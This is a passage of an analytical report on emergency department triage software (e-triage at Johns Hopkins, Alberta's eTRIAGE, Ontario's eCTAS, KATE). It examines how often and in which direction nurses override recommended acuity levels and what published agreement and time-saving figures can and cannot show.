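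Campagner and colleagues also point out that a switch rate doesn't show whether the switches were improvements. A nurse who drops a correct level for the tool's wrong one counts the same as a nurse who corrects a mistake. Measuring the rate could also lower it, since a nurse who has already entered a level may be reluctant to abandon it. Departments that show the recommendation first, as those using e-triage do, could therefore influence their nurses more than a measured switch rate suggests.

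### The claim of 70 to 85% reliability

Beckman Coulter's white paper instead compares the inter-rater reliability of ESI levels. It reports less than 60% in "a multi-national study" and between 70% and 85% in Johns Hopkins departments using TriageGO. The company concludes that nurses now rate the same patient more consistently.

Inter-rater agreement in triage is measured by having several nurses assess the same patient or written case, as *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* explains. Normally only one nurse triages each patient, so this takes a special study. The white paper doesn't describe such a study, give the number of nurses or patients, or define the percentage. The figure could even be agreement between nurses and the tool, since AHRQ's 80% falls within the same range.

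The "before" figure appears to be a mistake. The only multinational study of ESI reliability in the white paper's reference list is by Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, who gave standard written cases to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The nurses matched the official answers 59.2% of the time, but that is accuracy. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters. Alpha isn't a percentage of matches, so a direct comparison with 70 to 85% would be unsound. But the study doesn't support the white paper's claim that reliability was below 60%. (Levin was one of the study's authors and disclosed a financial interest in triage software.)

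Even if reliability did rise, nurses might not have become better at assessing patients. In a hypothetical group of patients who could be level 2 or level 3, half belong at each level. Two nurses working independently guess each patient's level, so each is right half the time and they match on half the patients. Both nurses then receive the same recommendation for each patient, which is also right only half the time. Each nurse independently accepts it without further thought for 60% of patients and guesses for the rest.

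Suppose two nurses each choose between two acuity levels by flipping a coin. They match on 50% of patients, and each is right half the time. Now suppose they get recommendations from a tool that is also right half the time, and each nurse independently accepts its recommendation for 60% of patients and flips a coin for the rest. Each nurse then enters the tool's level for 80% of patients, 60% by accepting it and 20% because the coin lands the same way. Both enter the tool's level for 64% of patients (0.8 × 0.8) and the other level for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they match on 68%, although each is still right only half the time. If both always accepted the recommendation, they would match on every patient and still be right for only half of them.

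Consistency still matters, because a patient's wait shouldn't depend on which nurse is on duty. But nurses also have to agree on the correct codes, as Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025) note in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, a study of nurses who triage emergency calls in Venice. They also describe "spurious agreement", in which two nurses choose the same code but disagree about how serious the case is. One might think a case is mild but send an ambulance with sirens for almost anything, while the other thinks it is serious and sends one only for serious cases. The same can happen between a nurse and a tool with its own cut-offs.

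### Easy cases and limits on overrides

An agreement rate also depends on which patients come in. Suppose 60% of a department's visits are easy, meaning that almost any nurse or tool would choose the same level. If agreement is 98% on those visits and 65.5% on the rest, the overall rate is 85%. If easy visits rose to 80% of the total and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise to 91.5%, but agreement would still be 65.5% on the harder visits, where a second opinion could help most.

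A case's acuity level may not show how hard it is to triage. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* suggests that most disagreement may involve levels 2 to 4, because level 1 patients are clearly critical and level 5 patients are clearly stable, but the studies it reviewed didn't report enough detail to check. Mistry and colleagues found that nurses were most accurate in the middle of the scale, where they were right on 76.4% of medium-acuity cases, compared with 44.1% of high-acuity and 54% of low-acuity ones. A better way to find the difficult cases would be to have several nurses assess the same cases without the tool, then report the tool's agreement rate separately for the cases they disagreed on.

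The one-level limit on overrides can also raise agreement. In the invented table, seven nurses moved a patient by two levels. If the software let them move only one, those visits would still count as overrides and the agreement rate would stay at 85%, but quadratic kappa would rise from 0.89 to 0.90. If the nurses decided a one-level change wasn't worth entering and accepted the recommendation instead, the agreement rate would rise to 85.7%. In both cases, measured agreement would rise because the software kept nurses from recording the level they wanted.

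## How often nurses change the recommended level

Published override rates range from about 2% to 15% of visits. The 15% rate comes from e-triage at Johns Hopkins, and the lower rates come from Canadian software that applies fixed rules. Most other tools in use appear to have no published rate.

### The two Johns Hopkins figures

In December 2017, *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* reported that triage nurses at Johns Hopkins agreed with e-triage's recommended level 85% of the time and overrode it 15% of the time. Johns Hopkins Hospital had fully adopted the tool more than a year earlier. The article doesn't give the number of visits, the period covered, or how much the rates varied among nurses. Its only reference is the retrospective study by Levin and colleagues, in which no nurse saw a recommendation, so the 85% must come from another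 source, presumably the hospital's own logs.

Levin is also the article's main source. He, Hinson and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties from the technology, according to a disclosure in ACEP Now. Fierce Healthcare's *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours* covers the same first year of use, but its only information on agreement is Levin's remark that nurses typically agree with the tool.

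The missing visit count matters mainly because readers can't tell which visits the calculation included. A patient in cardiac arrest may go straight to a treatment room before anyone enters the information the tool needs. Such a visit could count as an agreement, as an override, or not at all.

The nurses had also helped shape the tool. Five or six of them tried it well before the launch, and Levin's team later revised it using the reasons nurses entered for their overrides. A hospital that installs e-triage without involving its nurses in this way could see a different rate of agreement.

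Nurses in the project AHRQ describes could accept or override e-triage's level, but they also assigned a separate ESI level. AHRQ's 80% "concordance" is therefore most likely the share of visits in which the two levels matched, while the 85% is the share in which nurses accepted e-triage's level as final.

A nurse could, for example, accept e-triage's level 4 for the 20-year-old with chest pain and still record an ESI level of 3. That visit would count toward the 85% but not the 80%.

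The two figures may also cover different hospitals, so they don't establish that agreement rose from 80% to 85%. AHRQ's project was designed for two clinical sites. Medical Xpress (2017) reported in September that both Johns Hopkins Hospital and Howard County General Hospital were using e-triage, but the December article describes Howard County as still adopting it.

AHRQ concludes that the 80% agreement rate supports combining e-triage with nurses' judgment. But the rate can't support that conclusion without some evidence about whether the nurse or e-triage was right in the other 20% of visits.

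Levin and colleagues also published a conference abstract in 2018, *Machine-learning-based electronic triage: a prospective evaluation*. In ACEP Now, Hinson and Levin cite it as evidence that the hospital moved patients out of level 3 without adding risk or lengthening stays for low-acuity patients. They don't cite an agreement rate from it.

### How much nurses' own levels had already moved

The change in acuity levels at Johns Hopkins provides a rough check on whether the 80% agreement was independent. Nurses in the Hopkins system had placed close to 70% of patients at level 3 under ESI. After 12 months of e-triage, the share at Johns Hopkins Hospital was 50%.

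Suppose the tool recommended level 3 for about 50% of patients, while nurses kept assigning ESI levels as before. At least 20% of patients would then be level 3 under ESI and some other level under e-triage. Even if the two agreed on everyone else, they would match for at most 80% of patients. Two separate assessments of the same patients are very unlikely to agree that often.

The reported 80% therefore suggests that nurses' ESI levels had already moved toward the tool's, perhaps because they saw the recommendation first. This check is rough because the 50% describes final levels after overrides, and the project may have included a second hospital with a different mix of patients.

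If the mix of patients didn't change, the same shift means that at least a fifth of them got a different level than they would have under ESI. Heather Gardner, who managed clinical informatics for the department, said that level 5 alone went from less than 1% of patients to almost 10%. Nurses were accepting recommendations that differed from their previous practice, so the 85% doesn't measure how often they would have chosen the same level without the tool.

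### The three northeastern departments

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three departments in one northeastern health system introduced the same tool. The researchers, led by R. Andrew Taylor, later compared nurses who often agreed with the tool to those who agreed less often, so they must have had an agreement rate for each nurse. *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a press account of their 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, gives neither the overall rate nor the range across nurses.

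The press account also makes the denominator look about twice as large as it could be. It describes nurses using the tool for 176,648 patients, but *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, which analyzes the same departments, counts 83,404 visits in the six months before each site got the tool and 91,244 in the six months after. (These add up to 174,648, 2,000 fewer than the press figure.) Nurses could agree or disagree with a recommendation only in the second period, so an overall rate from this study would cover at most about 91,000 visits.

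After the departments introduced the tool, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. If the patients were otherwise similar, at least 11.5% of them were placed in a different band (high, middle or low acuity) than they would have been before. So nurses probably followed the tool often enough to change how the departments sorted patients. But we can't calculate the agreement rate from this shift, because nurses could override 5% or 25% of recommendations and produce the same final distribution if their upward and downward changes canceled out.

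### The Alberta training study

The most detailed published counts are more than 20 years old and come from rule-based software. *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* (Dong, Bullard and colleagues, 2007) studied eTRIAGE, an early program that applied the CTAS rules, at a large urban teaching hospital with about 67,000 emergency visits a year. Nurses could override the computed level and enter an explanation, such as "impression of higher acuity".

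The study had two phases. In October and November 2003, the duty nurses came from a staff of 77. The department had given 24 of them a three-hour course and asked them to teach the rest during normal shifts. From April to June 2004, the duty nurses were eight experienced volunteers who had received three more hours of training.

In both phases, a duty nurse triaged each patient with eTRIAGE. One of two study nurses then used eTRIAGE to assess the same patient without knowing the first result. The duty nurse's level determined the patient's care, and the study nurse's level never appeared on the chart.

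| Overrides | 2003 (513 patients) | 2004 (555 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty nurses | 9 (1.8%) | 15 (2.7%) |
| Study nurses | 54 (10.5%) | 43 (7.7%) |

The paper's abstract reports overrides at "approximately 10%" in both periods, but that figure fits only the study nurses. The nurses running triage overrode the software in 24 of 1,068 visits, or 2.2%. Citing the abstract's figure as the rate in routine care would overstate that rate about fourfold.

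The study doesn't show that additional training changed the override rate in either direction. The paper also describes overrides as falling slightly with training, and the total did fall from 63 to 58, but only because the two study nurses made fewer of them. Among the duty nurses, whose training the comparison was meant to test, overrides rose from 9 to 15, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

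Study nurses overrode the computed level more often than duty nurses did. For patients with non-traumatic chest complaints, duty nurses overrode none of the 89 computed levels, while study nurses overrode six. For the 41 mental health assessments, duty nurses again overrode none and study nurses six. Two possible reasons came up when the researchers asked the study nurses about this. Duty nurses in a crowded department may have been less willing to spend time on an override, and the two study nurses may have felt more expert with the software. It probably also mattered that a study nurse's override had no effect on the patient.

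### Accepting the software without agreeing about the patient

Nurses in Alberta often disagreed with each other about how urgent a patient was, even though they rarely overrode the computed level. In the first phase, duty nurses accepted 98% of the computed levels and study nurses accepted 89%, but the unweighted kappa between their final levels was only 0.30. Combined with the paper's counts of patients at each level, this implies that the two nurses chose the same level for about 53% of patients. In the second phase, the figure was about 60%.

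Overrides can't explain most of these mismatches. The two nurses assigned different levels to roughly 240 patients in the first phase but made only 63 overrides between them. So in at least about 175 cases, the software computed a different level for each nurse, and both nurses accepted it.

This can happen because the software works from what the nurse enters. The second nurse took a new history, and Dong and colleagues note that even the vital signs weren't always the same a short time later. Nurses may also have chosen different complaints or modifiers for the same symptoms. A 2% override rate therefore shows only that nurses rarely rejected the result of their own entries, not that a second nurse would have got the same result.

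### Ontario's eCTAS

Ontario's software, eCTAS, is based on the eTRIAGE design and is now far more widely used than the original was. The province agreed to fund it in 2015, after its auditor general reported that 38% of emergency patients were under-triaged. McLeod (2020) reports in a three-study doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool*, that by February 2020 eCTAS was mandatory and running in 115 departments, more than 90% of the province's total.

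The first of the three measured how often nurses agreed with an auditor, not how often they overrode a recommendation. A provincial auditor watched nurses triage patients in seven departments and independently assigned each patient a CTAS level. The nurse's level matched the auditor's for 567 of 752 patients (75.4%) before eCTAS and for 685 of 739 (92.7%) with it.

The remaining 7.3% is the share of visits where the nurse and the auditor chose different levels, not the share where the nurse overrode the software. Suppose eCTAS computes level 3 for a patient, and the nurse and the auditor both think the patient is a level 2. The visit counts as a match if the nurse overrides the software and as a mismatch if the nurse accepts the 3. The override rate could therefore be well above or below 7.3%.

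The auditor's presence may also have made nurses more careful, though the auditor watched them both before and after the change. In Ontario, the auditor heard the same interview as the nurse, whereas the study nurses in Alberta conducted their own. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 92.7% agreement in Ontario and about 60% in Alberta.

McLeod's other two studies are much larger. One measures how consistently 35 hospitals triaged 16 common complaints, and the other uses 354,176 visits to look at admissions, waiting times and patients who left without being seen. Neither has the override rate as an outcome. A provincial rate might be hard to interpret anyway, because hospitals can use the standard web application or build the rules into their own screens, and overriding may be easier on some screens than others.

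Physician's Weekly summarizes a study of routine care at a single large referral department in Canada. Nurses there changed 19,566 of the 229,744 CTAS levels computed for adult visits, or 8.5%.

### Tools with no published rate

More than 20 health systems were using KATE by March 2024, according to Brooks, but none appears to have published an override rate. TechTarget reports that managers at UMass Memorial assured nurses and their union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding the software, but the article doesn't mention how often nurses do it.

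KATE's accuracy test gives a minimum for how often its level would differ from a nurse's first judgment. KATE scored 16 percentage points higher than the nurses, so on at least 16% of the records it was right and the nurse was wrong. In live use, the final override rate could be lower than 16%, because some nurses would change their level after seeing KATE's. It could also be higher, because 16% is only the minimum rate of disagreement.

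Kaiser Permanente Northern California plans to introduce its own tool in 21 emergency departments. On an undated project page, AHRQ describes the team as still working to design, implement and evaluate it, so there are no adherence data yet. Even once the tool is running, it may not produce an override rate. The team expects it to show nurses a patient's risk of critical illness, risk of admission and suitability for fast-track care, and will decide how to present these after getting feedback from users. If the screen shows these three predictions but no recommended level, nurses will have nothing to override, and researchers will have to decide which acuity level each set of predictions implies before they can count disagreements.

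Outside North America, most of the available research tests software or asks nurses what they think of it. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) reviews six studies from South Korea, Germany, Greece, Taiwan and China, each with 146 to 22,272 patients. They include observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and trials of systems under development, and some of the software helps with documentation rather than acuity. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study in Istanbul, compares Infermedica software with ESI and the Manchester Triage System, a five-level scale common in Europe. Such a comparison can show how often the systems differ, but measuring overrides requires a nurse who sees a recommendation and has the authority to change it.

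Some nurses in China have already used such tools at work. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), an interview study, found that these nurses saw benefits during busy periods but were unsure of their own responsibilities when software was involved. Interviews can't measure how often nurses override recommendations, and no override rate from routine nursing use appears to have been published in any of these countries.

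This gap exists across the field. In their review, Hong and colleagues call the integration of these tools into nurses' real work "poorly defined". Hospitals probably have some of the missing numbers, since Beckman Coulter advises its customers to track agreement rates.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Source and setting | Visits | Matched | Differed | Levels compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
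| *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System*: e-triage, Johns Hopkins, 2017 | Not given | 85% | 15% | Recommended level and nurse's final level |
| AHRQ: e-triage, Johns Hopkins project, 2015–2018 | Not given | 80% | 20% | Recommended level and, most likely, nurse's separate ESI level |
| Dong and colleagues: eTRIAGE, duty nurses, 2003–2004 | 1,068 | 97.8% | 2.2% | Computed level and nurse's final level |
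| Dong and colleagues: eTRIAGE, study nurses, same patients | 1,068 | 90.9% | 9.1% | Computed level and study nurse's final level |
| Physician's Weekly: computed CTAS levels, one Canadian department | 229,744 | 91.5% | 8.5% | Computed level and nurse's final level |
| McLeod: eCTAS, seven Ontario departments | 739 | 92.7% | 7.3% | Nurse's final level and auditor's level |

Four of the six rows show override rates, but the other two, AHRQ's and McLeod's, probably don't. Among the four, a lower rate doesn't mean that the software was better or that nurses trusted it more.

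One reason is that nurses can influence a rule-based level before they accept it. McLeod lists 464 modifiers in eCTAS, including separate ones for sudden central pain rated 4 to 7 and 8 to 10 out of 10. A nurse who thinks the computed level is too low could change the pain score from 7 to 8. If the level then becomes more urgent, the record shows an accepted recommendation. E-triage doesn't use pain scores, so a nurse who disagrees with its recommendation because of a patient's pain has to override it.

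The tools also differ in how much they change nurses' usual triage decisions. The Alberta hospital had used CTAS for seven years before it introduced eTRIAGE, so the software applied rules its nurses already knew. E-triage replaced ESI with a new method and moved at least a fifth of patients to a different level. Nurses who override 15% of recommendations from a new method could be deferring to the software more than nurses who override 8.5% when the software mostly repeats what they would have decided themselves.

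Nurses using the same software can override it at very different rates. In Alberta, two groups of nurses used eTRIAGE in the same hospital to assess the same 1,068 patients, and one group overrode it four times as often as the other. The Johns Hopkins rate is less than twice the 8.5% from the Canadian department, although the two figures come from different software and different countries.

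## Which way nurses move the level, and whether the move was right

An override rate doesn't show whether nurses moved patients up or down, or whether the change was right. The largest study to look at both questions is the Canadian one, published in The Journal of Emergency Medicine in 2022, in which nurses changed 8.5% of computed levels. Its software applied the fixed CTAS rules and didn't learn from past patients, so the results may not carry over to tools like e-triage.

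Most of the 19,566 changes were upward, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly, which doesn't give the exact split or the number of levels patients moved. The researchers compared rates of hospital admission, intensive care consultation and death. The summary reports which groups of patients had more of these outcomes, but not the rates.

Nurses' tendency to move the level upward is a little surprising, because the software took patients' own pain ratings into account. *Impact of Pain Assessment on Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale Prediction*, which analyzes the same number of visits and probably the same department, describes a score that combines reported pain with other data. If nurses had mainly been discounting high pain scores, most of their changes would have been downward.

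### How the comparison works

The researchers looked only at visits where the nurse had changed the level. They grouped these visits first by the computer's level and then by the nurse's, and compared the outcomes. At levels 4 and 5, the nurses' groups had fewer admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than the computer's groups. At levels 1 and 2, these outcomes were at least as common in the nurses' groups as in the computer's.

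The computer's and the nurses' low-acuity groups contain largely different people. The nurse changed every level in this comparison, so the only patients in both groups are those moved between levels 4 and 5. The nurse moved everyone else in the computer's group up to levels 1–3, and everyone else in the nurses' group down from levels 1–3.

The finding is therefore mostly that patients whom nurses moved up out of the low-acuity levels had worse outcomes than patients whom they moved down into those levels.

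This is better evidence of nurses' skill than it may seem. Suppose 20% of patients with a computed level of 3 need admission, and 6% of those with a computed level of 4. The invented figures below show what would happen if nurses moved 500 patients up from level 4 to level 3 and 200 down from level 3 to level 4.

| | Patients | Need admission if nurses choose at random | Need admission if nurses choose well |
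|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's level 4, nurse's level 3 | 500 | 6% | 15% |
| Computer's level 3, nurse's level 4 | 200 | 20% | 4% |

The top row shows the computer's level 4 group, and the bottom row shows the nurses'. If nurses had chosen their level 4 patients at random, those patients would be ordinary level 3s and would look much sicker than the computer's group. The study found the opposite. Nurses must have been using something the computed level didn't capture, whether the patient's appearance or a detail in the record that the rules ignored.

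The same reasoning applies at levels 1 and 2. Random changes there would have filled the nurses' groups with less seriously ill patients, so even equal outcomes suggest some skill.

But nurses can tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones and still choose the wrong level for them. Suppose the 500 patients whom nurses moved up had needed admission 9% of the time instead of 15%. The comparison would still favor the nurses, 4% to 9%. Yet a 9% risk is much closer to that of the other level 4 patients (6%) than to that of the level 3 patients (20%), so many of the upward overrides would have been over-triage. To judge an override, researchers also need the outcomes of patients whose recommended levels the nurses accepted, at both the level the model recommended and the level the nurse chose.

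### Whether the level itself changes the outcome

Patients given a more urgent level are supposed to be seen sooner, and they generally are. In *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of 493,211 visits in Spain, physicians made their first entry after an average of 38 minutes for patients at level 1 and 81 minutes for patients at level 5. The difference in care may be larger than this gap, since staff treating the sickest patients often write their notes later. In *A deeper exploration of how ED nurses triage*, Wolf writes that the triage level sets the "trajectory" of the visit, and that under-triage is one important reason critically ill patients reach intensive care late.

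Admissions can be as circular a standard as resource counts, which is a problem for the Canadian study. A patient moved up may get more tests and be admitted, while a patient moved down may get a shorter workup and be sent home. The nurse would look right in both cases, even if the two patients were equally sick on arrival.

Changing the level would have to affect admissions a lot to explain the whole result. In the invented example, it would have to raise admissions from 6% to 15% among patients moved up and cut them from 20% to 4% among patients moved down. The real gap may be smaller, in which case a smaller effect could explain it.

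Deaths are a more useful measure here because the bias should go in the opposite direction. Earlier care should prevent some deaths among patients nurses moved up, and a longer wait might cause some among those they moved down. The nurses' low-acuity group still had fewer deaths, and if that difference is reliable, extra care can't easily explain it. But deaths among low-acuity patients are rare, so the comparison may be based on very few.

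Ontario's adoption of eCTAS offers a rough test of how much the triage level affects admissions. McLeod, Grewal and colleagues (2021) found that the software appeared to move patients from more urgent levels to less urgent ones. Admissions barely changed, though they should have fallen if a lower level by itself kept people out of the hospital. Patients waited about as long for a physician as before, and the share who left without being seen rose from 2.8% to 3.0%.

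This is reassuring, but a province-wide shift is different from an override. If many patients move down a level together, most keep their places in line. When a nurse overrides one patient's level, that patient moves ahead of or behind other patients. An override could therefore substantially affect that patient's care even if the provincial shift had almost no effect.

The Ontario study also shows that outcomes at a single level can be misleading. Admission rates rose at levels 3 and 4 after the change, which McLeod and colleagues attribute to patients moving down from the levels above. This shift in patients could raise the rates even if everyone's care stayed the same. McLeod and colleagues don't know whether the new levels were appropriate.

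### A check that the hospital's level couldn't influence

One way to avoid the problem is to compare the nurse's level with a judgment made before the hospital did anything. *Prehospital Application of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale* (Leeies, ffrench and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison for 14,378 adults who came to Winnipeg emergency departments by ambulance. Paramedics used a paper booklet to assign each patient a CTAS level just before handing the patient over. Nurses weren't supposed to see that level, and it played no part in care. The hospital's software then computed a level, which the nurse could override.

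| Compared with the paramedic's level | Computed level | Final level, after overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Same level or one level apart | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.437 | 0.452 |

Overrides brought the hospital's levels slightly closer to the paramedics'. The gain was 2.2 percentage points, or about 316 patients. That is small across all visits, but nurses probably overrode only a small share of the levels, so the average override may have helped more than these figures suggest.

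Paramedics aren't a perfect standard either, and they told the nurses what they had found, so both could have made the same mistake about a patient. The study shows that the overrides weren't entirely random, because random changes would normally have moved the two sets of levels further apart. Like the Canadian summary, it doesn't report results separately for upward and downward overrides.

### The visits nurses left alone

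The Canadian study's comparison excludes the 210,178 visits in which nurses accepted the computed level. Some of those levels were presumably wrong. If 2% were too low, for example, nurses would have left about 4,200 patients under-triaged, and the comparison would not count them.

Physician's Weekly concludes that nurse supervision appears safer than the algorithm alone. The evidence supports the narrower claim that nurses' changes were better than leaving the same patients at their computed levels. It can't show what share of dangerous recommendations nurses caught, because nobody counted the ones they missed.

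### Downward overrides for injured children in Taiwan

In a study of injured children, nurses mostly moved the level in the opposite direction. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma*, analyzed 45,364 visits to six Taiwanese emergency departments between 2015 and 2019. The software applied the Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale, a set of fixed rules adapted from CTAS. Nurses changed 1,144 levels (2.5%), 1,095 of them downward.

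The rules explain most of this. In 1,083 of the changed visits, the software had reacted to an abnormal heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level in a child who looked well and had a minor injury. Many of these children were frightened or upset, and 93% were under six. The software had put 1,052 of the 1,144 at level 2, where the target wait in Taiwan is 10 minutes, compared with 30 minutes at level 3.

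The paper reports outcomes for the changed visits as well as for each computed level, which allows the test that the Canadian summary doesn't:

| | Children | Admitted, or died in the department | Emergency surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed level 2 | 5,753 | 10.7% | 1.69% |
| Computed level 3 | 30,401 | 5.6% | 0.70% |
| Level changed by a nurse | 1,144 | 2.6% | 0.17% |

The children whose levels nurses changed were much less likely to need admission than others at level 2, and less likely than the average child at level 3. Only 30 of them (2.6%) needed admission. Even if all 30 had started at level 2, the admission rate among changed level 2 patients would have been 2.9%, about half the rate at level 3. Nurses were therefore right, on average, to lower these levels.

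The paper's rates imply that nurses moved two children who had emergency surgery from level 2 to level 3. By those rates, 97 children with a computed level of 2 had emergency surgery. After the nurses' changes, 95 of the children who had emergency surgery were at level 2, and the number at level 3 rose by two. Only two of the children whose levels changed had emergency surgery, so both must have moved from 2 to 3. The study defines emergency surgery as reaching the operating room within 90 minutes, so both children did, and any child who waited longer isn't in the count. One child whose level a nurse changed died in the emergency department, but the paper doesn't report the direction of the change.

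A lower level could also have made admission less likely, as in Canada. But physicians in Taiwan could see the original computed level in the triage notes, which may have limited the effect.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well the levels predicted outcomes before and after the nurses' changes. In models that also included age, sex, type of hospital and how the patient arrived, the area under the curve rose from 0.75 to 0.77 for hospitalization and from 0.84 to 0.85 for emergency surgery. These gains are small, as one would expect when nurses change only one level in 40.

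### The same software, but opposite directions

Differences between patients could explain why the Canadian and Taiwanese results differ, but nurses can also differ on the same patients. In the Alberta study of eTRIAGE, two groups of nurses assessed the same patients with the same software and tended to move the level in different directions.

| Source | Who made the overrides | Upward | Downward |
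|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's Weekly | Nurses in one Canadian department | Most of 19,566 | The rest |
| Liu and colleagues | Nurses triaging injured children in Taiwan | 49 | 1,095 |
| Dong and colleagues | Duty nurses in Alberta | 14 | 10 |
| Dong and colleagues | Study nurses in Alberta | 27 | 70 |

The duty nurses' 24 overrides are too few to show a preference. Dong and colleagues found that the study nurses clearly preferred to lower the level in both phases of the study. One possible explanation for the difference is that only the duty nurses' levels affected care. A duty nurse who lowers a level faces the consequences if the patient gets worse in the waiting room, while a study nurse can simply record what seems accurate. If so, overrides in routine care may be more cautious than nurses' actual opinions. But there were only two study nurses, so the difference could also come from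 personal habit.

An earlier study by the same group suggests that nurses' lower levels weren't necessarily better. In *Emergency triage comparing a novel computer triage program with standard triage* (2005), nurses working from memory assigned significantly less urgent levels than software-assisted assessments gave the same patients. An expert panel agreed more with the software (kappa of 0.43) than with the nurses (0.26), although the margins of error overlap. The nurses were triaging without the tool, so these weren't overrides. Still, they show that choosing a less urgent level than the software's can be a mistake in one department, even if it was usually right for injured children in Taiwan.

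### What to expect from machine-learning tools

None of the accounts of e-triage or KATE cited here, including the one that gives the 15% override rate at Johns Hopkins, reports how many overrides moved patients to a more urgent level and how many to a less urgent one.

Caution and some written rules both give reason to expect mostly upward overrides with e-triage. A patient who waits too long can die, while a patient who is seen too early mainly makes other people wait longer. *A deeper exploration of how ED nurses triage* reports that malpractice claims commonly allege under-triage by a nurse. As for written rules, when a patient's pain score doesn't match how the patient looks, Southern Health lets nurses lower the computed level by only one, but they can raise it as far as they think necessary if they suspect a threat to life or limb.

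The second reason is that e-triage puts more patients at levels 4 and 5 than nurses did under ESI, so nurses have more low recommendations to disagree with. At level 5, they can only disagree upward. Suppose a tool recommends level 5 for 10% of patients, and nurses override 15% of recommendations at every level. Upward moves from level 5 would then occur in 1.5% of visits and make up a tenth of all overrides. If the tool recommended level 5 for only 1% of patients, the share that nurses at Johns Hopkins assigned to level 5 before e-triage, those moves would make up a hundredth of all overrides, even though nurses were equally cautious in both cases.

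Mostly upward overrides would therefore fit either explanation. A hospital could distinguish between them by calculating the upward override rate for each recommended level. If nurses are simply cautious, they should often move patients from 3 to 2 as well as from 5 to 4. If they object mainly to the tool's use of the lowest levels, upward overrides should be common at 4 and 5 and much rarer at 3.

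Some evidence from Johns Hopkins points toward more downward overrides than either explanation suggests. *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* reports that nurses there became more comfortable assigning level 5. The tool also gave older patients more urgent levels than ESI had. Levin described a young person with abdominal pain who might move from level 3 to level 2 because of the risk of appendicitis. A nurse still thinking in ESI terms might want to return both patients to level 3. Old habits would then produce downward overrides from level 2 and upward ones from level 4.

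KATE could produce a different pattern because the nurse chooses first. A nurse who enters 3 and keeps it after KATE recommends 2 is counted as overriding downward, although the nurse never lowered the level. Such cases could be common, since nurses in the developers' test often rated level 2 patients too low.

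## The three-department study of nurses who agreed more and less

Researchers have compared nurses who often accepted e-triage's recommendations with nurses who accepted them less often, though nobody has published the direction of the overrides. The nurses who agreed more were better at triage, but agreeing may not have made them better, because good nurses would match a good tool more often even if they never looked at it.

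The comparison was part of a larger before-and-after study of three departments. Johns Hopkins had earlier run a similar before-and-after study of its own.

### Before and after at Johns Hopkins

In the AHRQ-funded project, researchers compared patients triaged under ESI with patients who came after nurses began using e-triage. Three accounts give different figures for the time saved: Beckman Coulter's white paper, Fierce Healthcare's report on the first year, and *Implementation of an Innovative Electronic Triage System in an Emergency Department*, a conference poster by Gardner, Toerper and Levin from the Hopkins team.

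| Source | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AHRQ | Time to the decision on admission | 58 minutes shorter |
| Beckman Coulter's white paper | Arrival to the decision to admit | 35 minutes shorter |
| Fierce Healthcare | Arrival to admission | About an hour shorter |
| AHRQ | Arrival to seeing a provider | 10 minutes shorter |
| AHRQ | Arrival to discharge | No change |
| Gardner and colleagues | Length of stay for discharged patients | 5% shorter |

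The 58-minute and 35-minute figures seem to describe the same interval. The white paper takes its 35 minutes from the 2018 conference abstract by Levin and colleagues. AHRQ's figure may cover a different period or a second hospital, or one figure may be a mean and the other a median, but neither source explains the difference. Together, the two figures support at most the conclusion that doctors decided on admission between half an hour and an hour sooner.

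The savings in bed hours were probably calculated from the minutes saved, so they aren't separate evidence. Fierce Healthcare gives about 14,000 hours a year and the white paper gives 8,500. Multiplying 58 minutes by about 14,500 admissions a year gives roughly the first figure, and multiplying 35 minutes by the same number gives roughly the second. An earlier decision also frees an emergency bed only if an inpatient bed is available, and the white paper describes backlogs of admitted patients waiting for one.

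The white paper also states that high-risk patients got emergency care 61 to 82 minutes sooner. It cites AHRQ's project page, which doesn't include that figure. Beckman Coulter's product page, *The Future of Triage is Here*, attributes the figure to an internal report on five US hospitals, with data "last analyzed in 2024", the year after the white paper came out. Without that report, readers can't tell which patients the company counted or what it compared them with.

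Gardner and colleagues report a 43% increase in "detection" of critical outcomes, from 10.8% to 15.5%. These figures are probably the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 who went on to die, enter intensive care or have an emergency procedure, since nurses can't plausibly have been recognizing only one critically ill patient in nine. That share can rise without nurses finding any more sick patients. If 108 of 1,000 high-acuity patients have a critical outcome, and nurses move 300 of the others down to level 3, the share becomes 108 of 700, or 15.4%.

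Even so, having fewer healthy people in the high-acuity group is useful, because the sick people in it compete with fewer others for rooms. Henry, the triage coordinator, says in the white paper that level 2 patients "are now sicker and getting cared for much faster".

The software's contribution to any improvement is also hard to isolate. Levin told Fierce Healthcare that his team had changed the mindset of senior triage nurses, who "don't do ESI anymore". The hospital therefore changed its software, its definition of acuity and its nurses' training at about the same time, and these accounts don't mention a comparison hospital that changed only some of them.

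The size of the shift in levels is uncertain too. Level 3 made up about 55% of patients after the change according to the white paper, but 50% according to the 2017 account of the first year. If 55% is right, at least 10 to 15% of patients got a different level than they would have under ESI, rather than at least a fifth.

### The study at Yale New Haven Health

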